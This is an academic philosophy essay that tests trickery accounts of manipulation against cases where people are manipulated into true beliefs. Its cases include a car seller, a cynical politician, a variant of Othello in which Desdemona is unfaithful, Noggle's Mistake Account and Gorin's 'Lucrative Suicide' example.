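# Manipulation into True Beliefs, Fitting Emotions and Good Desires: A Test for Trickery Accounts

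## Trickery accounts and the objection from true beliefs

In moral philosophy, manipulation is a way of getting other people to believe, want, feel or do something. Guilt trips, nagging, calculated flattery and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on yours) are commonly called manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the usual starting point is that manipulation differs from both coercion and rational persuasion. A coercer changes a person's options, as a mugger does when he threatens to beat her unless she hands over her wallet. A rational persuader offers her reasons and lets her weigh them. On the usual view, manipulation instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", as the philosopher Joseph Raz puts it.

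Some influence involves neither threats nor arguments, yet few people would call it manipulative, such as dressing up for a job interview. Some theorists say that manipulators bypass reason, but much non-rational influence seems innocent, such as a graphic warning about texting while driving. Others treat manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion, which fits nagging and peer pressure better than it fits sly tactics.

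Trickery theorists model manipulation on deception, in which one person gets another to hold a false belief. They say a manipulator gets someone into a faulty condition, which can be a false belief or a faulty desire, emotion or pattern of attention. The stock example is Shakespeare's Iago, who brings Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful and also makes him jealous, though nothing in her conduct warrants it. A theory of deception explains what is wrong with the belief, and the trickery account is meant to extend that explanation to the jealousy.

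### Three levers and their ideals

Most later writers start from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which collects eight examples of manipulation, several of them free of lies. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. A grown man sulks until his friend gives in. A class reportedly pays attention to the psychologist B. F. Skinner only when he steps towards the door, and soon has him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle argued that in each case the influencer is trying to lead someone astray. He pictured belief, desire and emotion as three levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting, and defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". He added that, strictly, the attempt is to make them violate the norms more than they already do, since few of us start from the ideal.

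The obvious ideal for beliefs is truth. Noggle added relevance, so that ideally a person attends to a belief if and only if it is true and bears on her situation. The "if" covers a charity that doesn't disclose how much of each donation goes on salaries, and the "only if" covers red herrings, which may be true. This complicates any objection that starts from true beliefs, because attending to a true belief can still fall short of the ideal when it distracts a person from something more important.

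For desires, the ideal is that they match what the person believes there is most reason to do. If the conditioning worked as told, Skinner came to want to move towards the door without thinking he had any reason to go there. Temptation violates the same ideal in a different way. Christ knows that he should go on fasting, and Satan tries to make his desire for bread the stronger one. Because the ideal depends on what the person believes about her reasons, it counts her desire as faulty if she comes to want something that really is good for her while still believing she has no reason to want it. That desire is arguably a good one if what counts is the reasons she actually has.

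Two ideals apply to emotions. The first is that an emotion should fit the facts in both kind and strength. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it, though the cancellation calls for no more than regret. The second, which Noggle took from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, is that an emotion should make the important things stand out. Jack wants to spend the holidays with his own family, so he reminds his partner Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping she will be too anxious to resist. Her anxiety may be reasonable given what she knows about the firm, but it has no bearing on whose parents to visit.

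For Noggle, then, no technique is manipulative in itself. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person's beliefs, desires or emotions. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is doing therapy. Someone who describes a famine vividly, so that a friend will give it the weight he thinks it deserves, is using moral persuasion.

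### Whose ideals?

All this assumes that someone can identify the ideal setting. Reasonable people disagree about that, especially for emotions. One person may think a slight deserves anger, while another thinks it deserves only annoyance. Noggle saw three possible standards. The first is objective, so whether a state is faulty doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The second and third are the target's and the influencer's views of how the target ought to think and feel.

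The three standards can yield different verdicts on the same case. Suppose a sincere racist tries to stir up racial fear in a neighbour who already half believes that such fear is proper. By the influencer's standard this is not manipulation, because he is moving the neighbour towards what he takes to be right. By the target's standard it probably isn't either. By an objective standard it is, since the fear is baseless. Noggle accepted the verdict of the influencer's standard and said that the man's vice is racism, which may be worse. He preferred this standard mainly because lying follows the same pattern, in that whether a speaker lies depends on what he believes and not on whether his statement is true. The philosopher Claudia Mills had taken a similar view in 1995, describing manipulation as passing off bad reasons as good ones while knowing that they are bad.

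Hanna (2015) takes the objective side in *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator introduces an objectively faulty mental state or bad reason into the target's deliberations. The same entry groups the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with him, though only by a cross-reference.

Anne Barnhill's position is harder to classify. Her workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, builds on Noggle's definition and keeps "the manipulator's" ideals as the standard through every revision. The definition in her 2014 chapter, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions ideals without saying whose, and in that chapter she suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question. If she is right, no single standard will fit everything people call manipulation,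 and counterexamples that rely on whether a case sounds like manipulation will carry less weight.

Hardly anyone defends the target's standard. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that it misses manipulators who exploit a weakness the target does not see as one, such as existing irrational guilt. He also objects to the influencer's standard. Suppose Egon sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever their beliefs, desires and emotions serve him. Everything he does to them for his own ends moves them towards that ideal, so by the influencer's standard he never manipulates anyone when he acts selfishly. When sympathy occasionally leads him to treat someone honestly, he thinks he is moving her away from her ideal state, so by the same standard he is manipulating her.

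Egon's case makes an objective standard appealing, because it would let us say that his victims are in a bad state whatever he thinks. But Werner points out that under such a standard, if two people carefully examined a question, agreed on what one of them should feel, and were both wrong, the one who encouraged the feeling would have manipulated the other. For some emotions, there may also be no objective fact about what is appropriate. According to Werner, Noggle later used the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective criteria for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer people towards the better option).

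### The objection

The objection from true beliefs is aimed at the objective standard. It can take the following form.

1. On the objective faulty-state view, an influencer manipulates a person only if she ends up in a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that is in fact faulty.
2. Some influencers manipulate people into states that have nothing wrong with them.
3. So the objective faulty-state view is false.

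The argument is valid, and premise 1 states the view in a somewhat stricter form than Hanna's, since a faulty state can enter someone's deliberations without being the state she ends up in. The dispute is therefore over premise 2. A defender can argue that the state in each supposed example is faulty after all, or he can concede that it is faultless and deny that the influencer manipulated anyone. The denial has some plausibility. Nobody can deceive you into a true belief, so a theorist who models manipulation on deception might expect that nobody can manipulate you into a faultless desire or emotion. The objector has to persuade us that "manipulate" differs from "deceive" in this respect.

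Examples for premise 2 come from two sources, one of which is luck. Suppose a man is selling a car whose brakes he believes are worn out. He leaves another car's receipt for new brakes on the passenger seat, where the buyer will see it, and she concludes that the brakes are new. Unknown to the seller, the previous owner had replaced them, so he has given her a true belief while trying to give her a false one. The example avoids an outright lie because Barnhill, unlike Noggle, does not count plain lying as manipulation, and the example should not depend on that dispute.

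The other source is cynicism. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, and it is hard to say what more they should have done. Klenk uses the term "hijacking" for this kind of manipulation, which exploits the proper working of people's minds. In a companion case, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents into perfectly reasonable anger that will put off undecided voters.

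The seller produced a true belief by luck, and if he keeps planting receipts he will mostly leave people with false beliefs. A cynic, however, can reliably produce faultless states, because good arguments may be what works best on a reasonable audience. The two sources also bear differently on the choice of standard. The influencer's standard easily handles the seller, who took the belief he was planting to be false, but it does not help with the politician. She need not think that the voters' conclusion is mistaken or that their concern for the environment is misplaced, so she does not try to lead them away from anything she considers ideal, and by Noggle's 1996 definition she does not act manipulatively. Cynicism is therefore a problem for trickery accounts generally, if it is a problem at all.

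Whether it is one depends on the intuition that the politician manipulates her voters, which seems less firm than the intuition about the seller. Some people will say she is a hypocrite but not a manipulator. Still, the idea behind Klenk's case has a precedent among defenders of trickery accounts. Mills wrote that the manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which describes the politician exactly. Mills added that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Presumably good reasons can work too, so someone who picks reasons purely for their effect will sometimes pick good ones.

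### State, route and aim

Something may have gone wrong in any of three places: the state the target ends up in, the route by which she got there, or the aim of the person who influenced her.

The buyer's final belief, that the brakes are new, is true, but she reaches it through the false belief that the receipt is for this car. The seller's aim is bad. In Klenk's politician case, the voters' mental state is sound, and so is the way they reach it, as far as their own reasoning goes. If there is a fault, it lies with the politician. Klenk also discusses a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Wanting the salad is good for the pupils, and the manager means well, but the way they come to want it looks doubtful, since they choose it because of where it is placed.

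Critics and defenders can misunderstand each other here, because using an objective standard and applying it only to a person's resulting states are separate commitments. Whether an inference is bad doesn't depend on the influencer, any more than whether its conclusion is true. A theorist could therefore keep an objective standard, apply it to the route as well, and say that the buyer has made a real mistake on the way to a true belief. Noggle's later Mistake Account moves in this direction by counting mistakes in a person's mental processes as well as in the resulting states. This gives up the simple comparison with deception, where only the resulting belief matters. The line between state and route is also not entirely sharp, because the 1996 ideals include attending to what is relevant, and a pattern of attention is both a condition someone is in and part of how she reaches her next belief.

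Placing the fault in the influencer's aim is a larger change. It easily describes the politician as someone who did not care whether her arguments were good so long as they worked, but it also implies that a person can manipulate others by influencing their minds in ways that would be unobjectionable from someone more sincere. It also raises the question of how much of an aim manipulation requires. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation can consist in wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets her to do it, and that the manipulator need not be aware of intending this, so on her view a bad aim may be little more than carelessness.

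### Attempt or success

The verb in premise 2 is also ambiguous. Noggle defined acting manipulatively, which he took to be more basic than being manipulated. His definition describes an attempt, so an act can meet it before the target reacts, much as a liar has lied whether or not his listener believes him. Barnhill thinks this describes something other than manipulation. "Manipulation is a success term", she writes, and to manipulate someone is to have actually affected her. Her first repair to Noggle's definition therefore requires making someone fall short of the ideals, not just attempting to.

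If the premises are about attempts, they lose their force, because an attempt to produce a fault is still an attempt when it produces none. If they are about success, a defender of the objective view can say that the car seller tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. His conduct was manipulative, and we can blame him for it, but the buyer was lucky. Attempted murder works the same way. A man who stabs a corpse, thinking it is a sleeping enemy, has attempted murder because of what he believed, but he has murdered no one, because his victim was already dead. Similarly, the objective standard could determine whether someone manipulates, while the influencer's beliefs determine whether he tries to.

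This reply depends on what the seller was trying to do. Klenk asks whether, on a trickery account, the manipulator aims to get the target into a faulty state or merely into a particular state that happens to be faulty. If the seller wanted only for her to believe that the brakes are new, he was aiming at a true belief, and on the objective standard he did not even try to manipulate her. The defender must say that he was aiming at a false belief as such, which in practice means a belief he took to be false.

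It is also somewhat odd to call the seller's effort a failure. He wanted to sell the car, and the buyer bought it because the receipt he had planted made her believe what he intended. Everything went as he had planned except for a fact about the brakes that neither of them knew. If she later learns the whole story, she may well say "he manipulated me", and it would be pedantic to correct her to "he tried to". This seems to be the objector's best evidence that manipulation succeeds when the influence works, whether or not it leaves the target with a faulty mental state. But it is evidence about how people use the word, and Barnhill found that usage inconsistent.

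A defender of the objective view cannot describe the politician's case as a failed attempt, because she did not try to put a fault into anyone's mind. The defender must find something wrong with what her voters believe or how they came to believe it, or else deny that she manipulated them.

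## Iago and a Desdemona who really is unfaithful

Iago manipulates Othello, and on the objective view this is partly because Othello ends up wrong about his wife. To see how much that matters, we can change the play so that Desdemona and Cassio are having an affair without Iago knowing. Iago still hates Othello, believes Desdemona is faithful, and sets out to persuade Othello that she isn't. The story should stop before the murder, since no affair could make murder a fitting response. Up to that point, Othello's belief is true, and his jealousy is at least about a real affair.

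The affair has to be with Cassio. If Desdemona were seeing somebody else, Othello would still be wrong about who her lover was, and a defender of the objective view could point to that mistake.

### The lie and the handkerchief

Noggle describes an Iago who works by insinuation, "without lying outright". This Iago plants suspicions, and Othello treats as evidence things he would normally have ignored, such as Desdemona's handkerchief turning up in Cassio's possession. In the play Iago also lies, for instance when he reports what Cassio supposedly said in his sleep. Separating the two methods helps because Othello plays a different part in each.

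We can consider the lie on its own. Iago falsely tells Othello that he saw Desdemona leave Cassio's lodgings at dawn. Othello has served with Iago for years and, like nearly everyone else in the play, thinks him honest. Othello has also just promoted Cassio over Iago, which is a reason to be careful about anything Iago says against Cassio, but we can suppose that never happened. Othello believes Iago, and it is not clear what he has done wrong, since people learn most of what they know by taking the word of others who seem sincere and well placed to know. His conclusion that Desdemona is unfaithful is true, and his reasoning looks perfectly good.

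Suppose Iago tells no lies and only leaves the handkerchief in Cassio's room. Othello sees Cassio with it and concludes at once that Desdemona gave it to him as a lover's token. He doesn't consider that Cassio might have borrowed it or picked it up off the floor. His belief that Desdemona is unfaithful is true, but he reached it by bad reasoning.

An objective theorist who considers how Othello reached his belief, as well as the belief itself, can therefore say that Iago manipulates him with the handkerchief. Massimo Renzo's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, allows for this. Renzo holds that a manipulator induces people to fall short in responding to their reasons, and that someone can fall short by doing what she has reason to do for the wrong reason. He is writing about reasons for action, but the idea extends naturally to belief, since Othello believes something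 true for a poor reason.

The lie is harder to explain as a case of bad reasoning. Othello's reason is that a reliable friend saw her, which would be an excellent reason if it were true. If manipulation required bad reasoning, Iago could manipulate careless people but not careful ones, even when he did exactly the same thing to both. Setting plain lies aside, as Barnhill does, would not help, because the same problem arises if Iago asserts nothing and instead forges a love letter well enough to fool an expert. Othello could examine the letter with all reasonable care and still believe it.

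### A failed attempt?

A defender of trickery accounts can say that Iago, like the car seller, tried to manipulate someone and failed, just as an attempt to deceive fails if the other person ends up believing something true.

In a well-known example, Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War whose captors want to know where his comrade Ramón Gris is hiding. Pablo thinks that Gris is at his cousins' house, so he tells his captors to look in the cemetery to make fools of them. But Gris has quarrelled with his cousin and moved to the cemetery, where the soldiers find him and shoot him. Most people would probably say that Pablo lied, though Werner notes that philosophers disagree about whether a lie has to be false or the speaker only has to think it is. It is much clearer that Pablo did not deceive the soldiers about where Gris was, although he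 tried to.

Pablo's plan, however, depended on the soldiers' belief being false, because he wanted them to search the wrong place. It failed when they searched the right one. Iago's plan, like the car seller's, works just as well if the belief is true.

We can check whether this is what matters by changing Pablo's plan. Suppose he only wants the soldiers out of the building for an hour, so he names the cemetery because it is far away, and they go. If Gris is in fact there, Pablo still has not deceived them about where Gris is. But it seems right to say that he manipulated them into leaving, and we can say so without knowing where Gris is. This supports the suggestion from the car seller's case that manipulation succeeds when the influence has its intended effect, although this case too is only evidence about usage.

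The theory of deception is also less settled than this comparison assumes. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Shlomo Cohen (2023) complains that philosophers don't agree on what either "deception" or "manipulation" means, and so risk arguing past each other. He had earlier argued that a person can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to that earlier work, contends that such cases are more common than Cohen suggests and defends a definition of deception based on evidence. If either is right, whether someone has been deceived depends partly on how the false belief came about. A trickery theorist who looked only at whether the final belief was true would then be using a simpler standard than the theory of deception he is borrowing from.

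### Beliefs that are true but not warranted

The defender might instead say that a belief is faulty unless it is warranted as well as true. "Warranted" has to mean more than "reasonable" here, because Othello's belief after the lie is both reasonable and true.

Edmund Gettier published the standard examples of this combination in 1963. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it, because its truth has nothing to do with his grounds. Othello is in the same position, because he would have believed Iago just as firmly if Desdemona had been faithful.

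So the defender should say that the ideal for beliefs is knowledge, and that Iago leaves Othello with a belief that isn't knowledge. This covers the lie, the forged letter and the handkerchief, and it places the fault in Othello's final state, as the objective view originally did.

The main difficulty is that Noggle's definition requires the manipulator to try to make someone fall further short of the ideals than she already does. Before Iago spoke, Othello reasonably but falsely believed that his wife was faithful, so he lacked knowledge then too. Iago's lie replaced that belief with one that is reasonable and true. Othello is no further from knowledge than he was, and is arguably closer. The defender could drop the comparison and ask only whether the new belief is faulty. But then he needs something else to distinguish Iago from an honest friend who mistakes another woman for Desdemona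 at dawn. The friend leaves Othello with the same lucky true belief, and nobody would say that she manipulated him. The obvious difference is that Iago meant to give Othello a belief with no real basis. Most theorists would allow this appeal to intention, but it means that the fault in Othello's belief isn't enough by itself to make Iago's lie manipulative.

### What Othello believes about Iago

The fault may instead lie in what Iago leads Othello to believe about Iago himself. Othello is right about Desdemona, but he falsely believes that Iago saw her and is telling him what he knows. Radim Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) defends Noggle's theory against a challenge from Moti Gorin and, in doing so, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. If that is right, it doesn't matter that Iago's claim about Desdemona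 happens to be true, because he still deceives Othello about himself.

The idea holds even when Iago does not lie. Suppose Othello has learned to distrust him and believes the opposite of whatever he says about Cassio. Iago knows this and tries a double bluff. He tells Othello that Desdemona is faithful, which he thinks is true, and Othello concludes that she isn't. She is in fact unfaithful, so what Iago said is false, and he has given Othello a true belief while trying to give him a false one. Othello is still wrong about Iago, though, because he thinks Iago was trying to hide an affair.

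A fault keeps turning up because Iago has no evidence of an affair. If he gives Othello something that passes for evidence, Othello must be wrong about what it is or where it came from. If he gets Othello to reach the conclusion without evidence, Othello reasons badly. So whenever an influencer has no evidence and the belief he induces is true by luck, an objective theorist who examines every step that led to the belief should be able to find a mistake.

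The argument fails if what Iago takes for worthless evidence is really good evidence. Suppose that he finds a love letter to Cassio in Desdemona's name, assumes that somebody forged it as a joke, and gives it to Othello as genuine, which it is. Othello knows his wife's handwriting, compares it carefully and believes what he reads. He now has a true belief for a good reason, and most people would say that he knows. He has a false belief about what Iago thinks of the letter, but it plays no part in convincing him. It seems natural to say here that Iago tried to manipulate Othello and ended up informing him. If so, that helps the objective view, because "tried" starts to sound right just when Othello's route to his belief no longer contains a fault that matters.

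Bělohrad's claim is more ambitious than a repair for lucky truths, and it is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything. False beliefs about other people's attitudes are also extremely common. A shop assistant who pretends to be delighted to see you gives you a false belief of this kind, but it may not affect what you buy. Defenders of the objective view should therefore require that the influence work through the false belief. Iago's lie meets this requirement, because Othello would not have believed it if he had known that Iago was making it up.

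Still, this is awkward, because the theorist has to point to a different fault in the altered play, even though Iago says the same things and Othello thinks the same thoughts. In Shakespeare's play, the obvious fault is that Othello is wrong about Desdemona. The theorist would do better to say that Othello's false belief about Iago made this manipulation in both plays, and that his false belief about Desdemona in Shakespeare's play was part of the damage.

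### How far Iago moves him from the evidence

So far Othello has either believed the charge or not, but we can also describe his belief as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose his credence that Desdemona is unfaithful starts at 0.1, as the evidence supports, and Iago raises it to 0.9. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Since the charge is true, Iago has reduced Othello's inaccuracy by this measure from (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01.

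Expected error gives the opposite result. If the evidence supports 0.1, then a credence of 0.1 has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, whereas a credence of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. In general, when the evidence supports p and a person's credence is x, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that would remain however well Othello reasoned. The term (x − p)², here 0.64, is the penalty for departing from the evidence. It is positive whether his credence is too high or too low, and whether or not Desdemona is unfaithful. So an objective theorist can call a credence faulty when it departs from the evidence, and can still count Iago as manipulating Othello when Desdemona happens to be unfaithful.

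But whose evidence supports 0.1? It can't be all of Othello's, because Othello has seen the handkerchief in Cassio's possession and doesn't know that Iago put it there. Suppose that a sensible person in his position would think this four times as likely if Desdemona were unfaithful as if she were not. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, he should move to odds of 4 to 9, which is a credence of about 0.31. To get to 0.9 he would have to think the discovery 81 times as likely if she were unfaithful, which is absurd for a handkerchief. It is not absurd for the word of a friend who has never been known to lie and who says that he saw her. So the four possible bodies of evidence give quite different results:

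| Who has the evidence | Credence it supports | Expected error of 0.1 | Expected error of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows about Iago's trick but not the affair | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Othello, after seeing the handkerchief | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Othello, after hearing the lie | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Someone who knows about the affair | 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

On Othello's own evidence, the handkerchief should have raised his credence only slightly, to 0.31, but he reasoned badly and raised it to 0.9. After the lie, however, his evidence supports exactly the credence he has. On the evidence of someone who knew everything, Othello ought to be certain that Desdemona is unfaithful, and Iago has brought him most of the way there. In this story, Iago knows about the trick but not the affair, so his evidence supports a credence of 0.1.

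This seems to bring the influencer's point of view back into an account that was supposed to do without it, though only in part, because Iago could be wrong about what his own evidence supports. We could also reach 0.1 without mentioning what Iago knows, by asking what credence Othello's evidence would support if somebody told him where the handkerchief came from, or that Iago had invented the sighting. This is probably the objective theorist's best version of the standard. But it requires a reason for correcting Othello about the handkerchief and not about his wife, presumably that Iago is responsible for the misinformation about the handkerchief. The theorist then can't say what is wrong with Othello's credence without looking at what Iago did.

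### Letting Iago's beliefs decide

Noggle avoided these complications in 1996 by making the influencer's beliefs the standard. Iago thinks Desdemona is faithful and tries to convince Othello she isn't, so he acts manipulatively. Similarly, someone who asserts P while thinking it false has lied "even if P turns out to be true". By this standard, the lie, the planted handkerchief, the double bluff and the genuine letter are all manipulative actions.

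Noggle prefers this view because of the parallel with lying, and because he thinks rejecting it would have strange consequences. A person could then tell an especially sneaky lie to get someone to do what she otherwise would not without acting manipulatively, while a person who asserted what he sincerely took to be true and relevant could be acting manipulatively. Noggle then appeals to symmetry to extend the view from beliefs to desires and emotions.

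The other reason, Noggle argues, is that a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who cannot tell when they are breaking it. On an objective standard, people would often act manipulatively without knowing it, since they can be wrong about what is true, relevant or fitting. On the target's standard, they would have to know what the target thought ideal for herself to tell whether they were manipulating her.

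Neither reason is conclusive. Werner points out that one can keep the parallel with lying but draw the opposite conclusion, by holding that a lie must be false as well as insincere. Pablo would then not have lied, which some philosophers are willing to accept, though Iago would still have lied about what he saw. As for knowledge, Werner reports the philosopher Kate Manne's observation that Noggle has only changed who has trouble telling whether an act is manipulative. The influencer can now tell, but the target and everyone else find it difficult. Noggle admits this. To find out whether Smith acted manipulatively in making Jones angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that it is better to teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to set up a system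 of blame and punishment.

The best-known objection to the influencer's standard is the case of the sincere racist, and a sincere Iago raises the same problem. In the play, Iago claims to know that Venetian wives hide their affairs from their husbands. Suppose he believes this out of contempt for women, concludes that Desdemona must be unfaithful, and tells Othello so. He is telling Othello what he takes to be the truth, so on Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating him, however baseless the charge.

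Suppose, though, that this sincere Iago also plants the handkerchief. He resembles a policeman who plants a knife on a suspect he is sure is guilty. He believes the conclusion, but he wants Othello to treat the handkerchief as evidence for it when he knows it is not. In Iago's own judgment, that violates Noggle's ideal of attending only to what is true and relevant. So Noggle can say that this Iago acts manipulatively, but only if the influencer's standard, like the objective one, takes account of how Othello is supposed to reach the conclusion.

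Werner makes the racist case harder to accept. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student from an oppressed group in an elaborately condescending way, both because he thinks she ought to be afraid of people like him and because he wants to stop her thinking clearly. Hanna's paradigm of manipulation is very similar: a tone of voice meant to deter a person from thinking for herself. But the principal may believe that this student should ideally obey without thinking, and then he does not act manipulatively by the influencer's standard.

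The philosopher Gillian Brock had already raised a milder version of the complaint with Noggle, through the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle replied that such a person isn't manipulative, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar. This seems reasonable for the flat-earther, who is only passing on what he believes, but it is less convincing for the principal, who is trying to damage the student's ability to find out that the principal is wrong.

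Werner's most original objection is that the influencer's standard does not tell even a conscientious person what to do. She has to ask what would be ideal for the other person, judged by her own ideals. If she imagines herself, otherwise unchanged, in the other's place, she may miss what is good for someone with different needs and commitments. If she takes on all of the other's values, she is no longer using her own, and the standard is nearly the same as the target's. Noggle does not say where between these she should stop. Werner thinks that he cannot, because that would require a view about what is really good for the target, which the influencer's standard was meant to avoid. Werner draws a comparison with a supposed biography of David Hume that resembles the life of Aretha Franklin, where at some point we have to ask whether the book is about Hume, whatever its author says.

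This objection is much weaker for beliefs than for desires and emotions. Iago can decide whether Desdemona is faithful without imagining himself as Othello, since the answer is the same for both of them. Werner himself notes that a speaker can follow the rule against lying just by not contradicting her own commitments, whereas to follow a rule against manipulation she has to consider someone else's ideal state. So lying may be a good model for what Iago does to Othello's beliefs but a poor one for manipulation in general. If so, the weak point in Noggle's argument is his appeal to symmetry.

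### The Mistake Account

Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The definition is meant in large part to bring trickery and pressure under one theory. A faulty mental state is one kind of mistake. Noggle counts akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement about what is best, as another, and he holds that pressure such as nagging works only when the target acts akratically. According to his own entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he also suggests that the theory could be stated in terms of how well people track their reasons.

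The Mistake Account easily handles most of the altered play. Othello's inference from the handkerchief is a mistake in a mental process. His reasoning from Iago's lie may contain no bad step, but his belief that Iago saw her is a mistaken mental state, and Iago's influence works through it. The account's words "operates by" exclude the shop assistant's feigned delight when it makes no difference to what you buy, and they allow a mistake to count even though the final belief is true.

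They do not settle who decides what a mistake is. Werner, discussing the version of the account that Noggle published in 2020, thought it seemed neutral on the question. He added that Noggle presented it as an extension of his earlier theory and not a revision, which may mean that Noggle still had the influencer's standard in mind. The 2026 revision of Noggle's encyclopedia entry is slight evidence the other way, since it lists his 1996 paper as a defence of the influencer's standard and does not mention the book at that point. The ordinary meaning of the word also favours an objective reading, since if I think you have made a mistake and you have not, I am mistaken.

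The choice of reading doesn't matter for the lie and the handkerchief. Iago knows that he did not see Desdemona and that he planted the evidence, so Othello's mistakes are mistakes both in fact and by Iago's standard. The readings differ on the genuine letter, which Iago thinks is a forgery. On the objective reading, he does not manipulate Othello, because his influence does not operate by a mistake. On the influencer's reading he does, because he thinks he is getting Othello to trust a fake. The readings also differ on the racist principal, whom we can condemn as a manipulator only on the objective reading. Together, the two cases seem to favour the objective reading, provided one accepts that Iago only attempts to manipulate Othello with the letter.

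Noggle and Cohen have since debated the Mistake Account in a 2026 exchange in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, where each presents his own theory and comments on the other's. De Marco and Davies introduce the exchange in *Manipulation: A Debate*. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Cohen's work for two doubts about the account. The first is whether pressure works through akrasia. That doubt is understandable, since a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may have sensibly decided that some peace is worth letting the teenager have a phone. The second is whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is bad.

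The altered play makes the second doubt more pressing. If manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, then Iago's trick with the handkerchief should be hardly bad at all, since Othello's mistake leaves him better informed about his marriage. But Othello would have a serious complaint against Iago if he found out. Noggle could answer that a mistake is bad in itself even when it turns out well, just as a slip in an engineer's calculation is a fault even if a later slip cancels it. However, the engineer's slip does not wrong anyone. Othello would complain that Iago caused his mistake on purpose and used it, and it is not obvious that the badness of mistakes explains that complaint.

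Cohen's own theory, as the encyclopedia summarises it, does not require a fault in Othello. He thinks that manipulation has no strict definition, and that we call an influence manipulative when it resembles the clearest examples closely enough, which depends largely on whether the influencer seems to operate a person like a machine. The features that count include an intention to influence in that way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, and unwanted effects on the target. The truth of the resulting belief is not on the list, so the altered Iago looks about as manipulative as the original. The effects on Othello may still be unwanted, since he says in the play that he would have been happy if the whole camp had slept with his wife, so long as he had known nothing about it.

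Cohen would probably not treat the altered play as refuting any account of manipulation. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025) he writes that we should expect some vagueness in describing social phenomena, so showing that a definition lacks necessary and sufficient conditions does not refute it. He also holds that manipulation is not typically bad. If he is right, classifying what Iago did as manipulation would not be enough to explain what Othello has to complain about.

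## A cousin who gives sound arguments for his own gain

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls the following case "Lucrative Suicide". Jacques believes in God. After long reflection, he has concluded that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James will inherit a good deal of money when Jacques dies. James therefore finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to lose his faith and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments through, accepts them and takes his own life.

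We can also suppose that the arguments are sound, so Jacques's new belief is true and he holds it for good reasons. The example does not depend on atheism, so a reader who finds that supposition hard to accept can instead imagine that Jacques lives for a brother lost at sea, and that James brings him conclusive evidence that the brother drowned.

This case is harder for the objective view than Iago's lucky lie. The lie gave Othello a true belief, but he reached it through a false one, that Iago had seen something. Jacques relies on nothing false. He believes the conclusion because it follows from true premises, and he doesn't have to take James's word for anything. If he is a careful reasoner, it isn't luck that he arrived at the truth, since he would have rejected a bad argument. So an objective theorist can examine every step that led to Jacques's atheism and find nothing wrong. She also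 can't say that James tried to mislead him and failed, as she could say of the Iago who took a genuine letter for a forgery, because James knows that his arguments are good.

### Where the case comes from

Gorin was arguing against what he took to be the dominant view of manipulation, that a manipulator always bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. He was not singling out trickery accounts. He uses "rational capacities" to mean, roughly, the abilities to revise one's beliefs logically, weigh options by one's own values, adjust to new information and act on one's judgement.

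Some manipulators do bypass these abilities, like the dean in the philosopher Alfred Mele's example who has psychologists brainwash an academic into working harder. But most manipulators don't, as Gorin shows with a case called "Election". Jones, a candidate for president, needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he keeps quoting Scripture, although he doubts that God exists. He wants voters to infer that he is like them and therefore deserves their support, which they can't do without using their reason.

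A trickery account can accommodate "Election", since the voters form a false belief about Jones's character and vote for him because of it. The case refutes only the idea that manipulators bypass reason altogether, and a defender of that idea can fall back on the claim that they subvert it.

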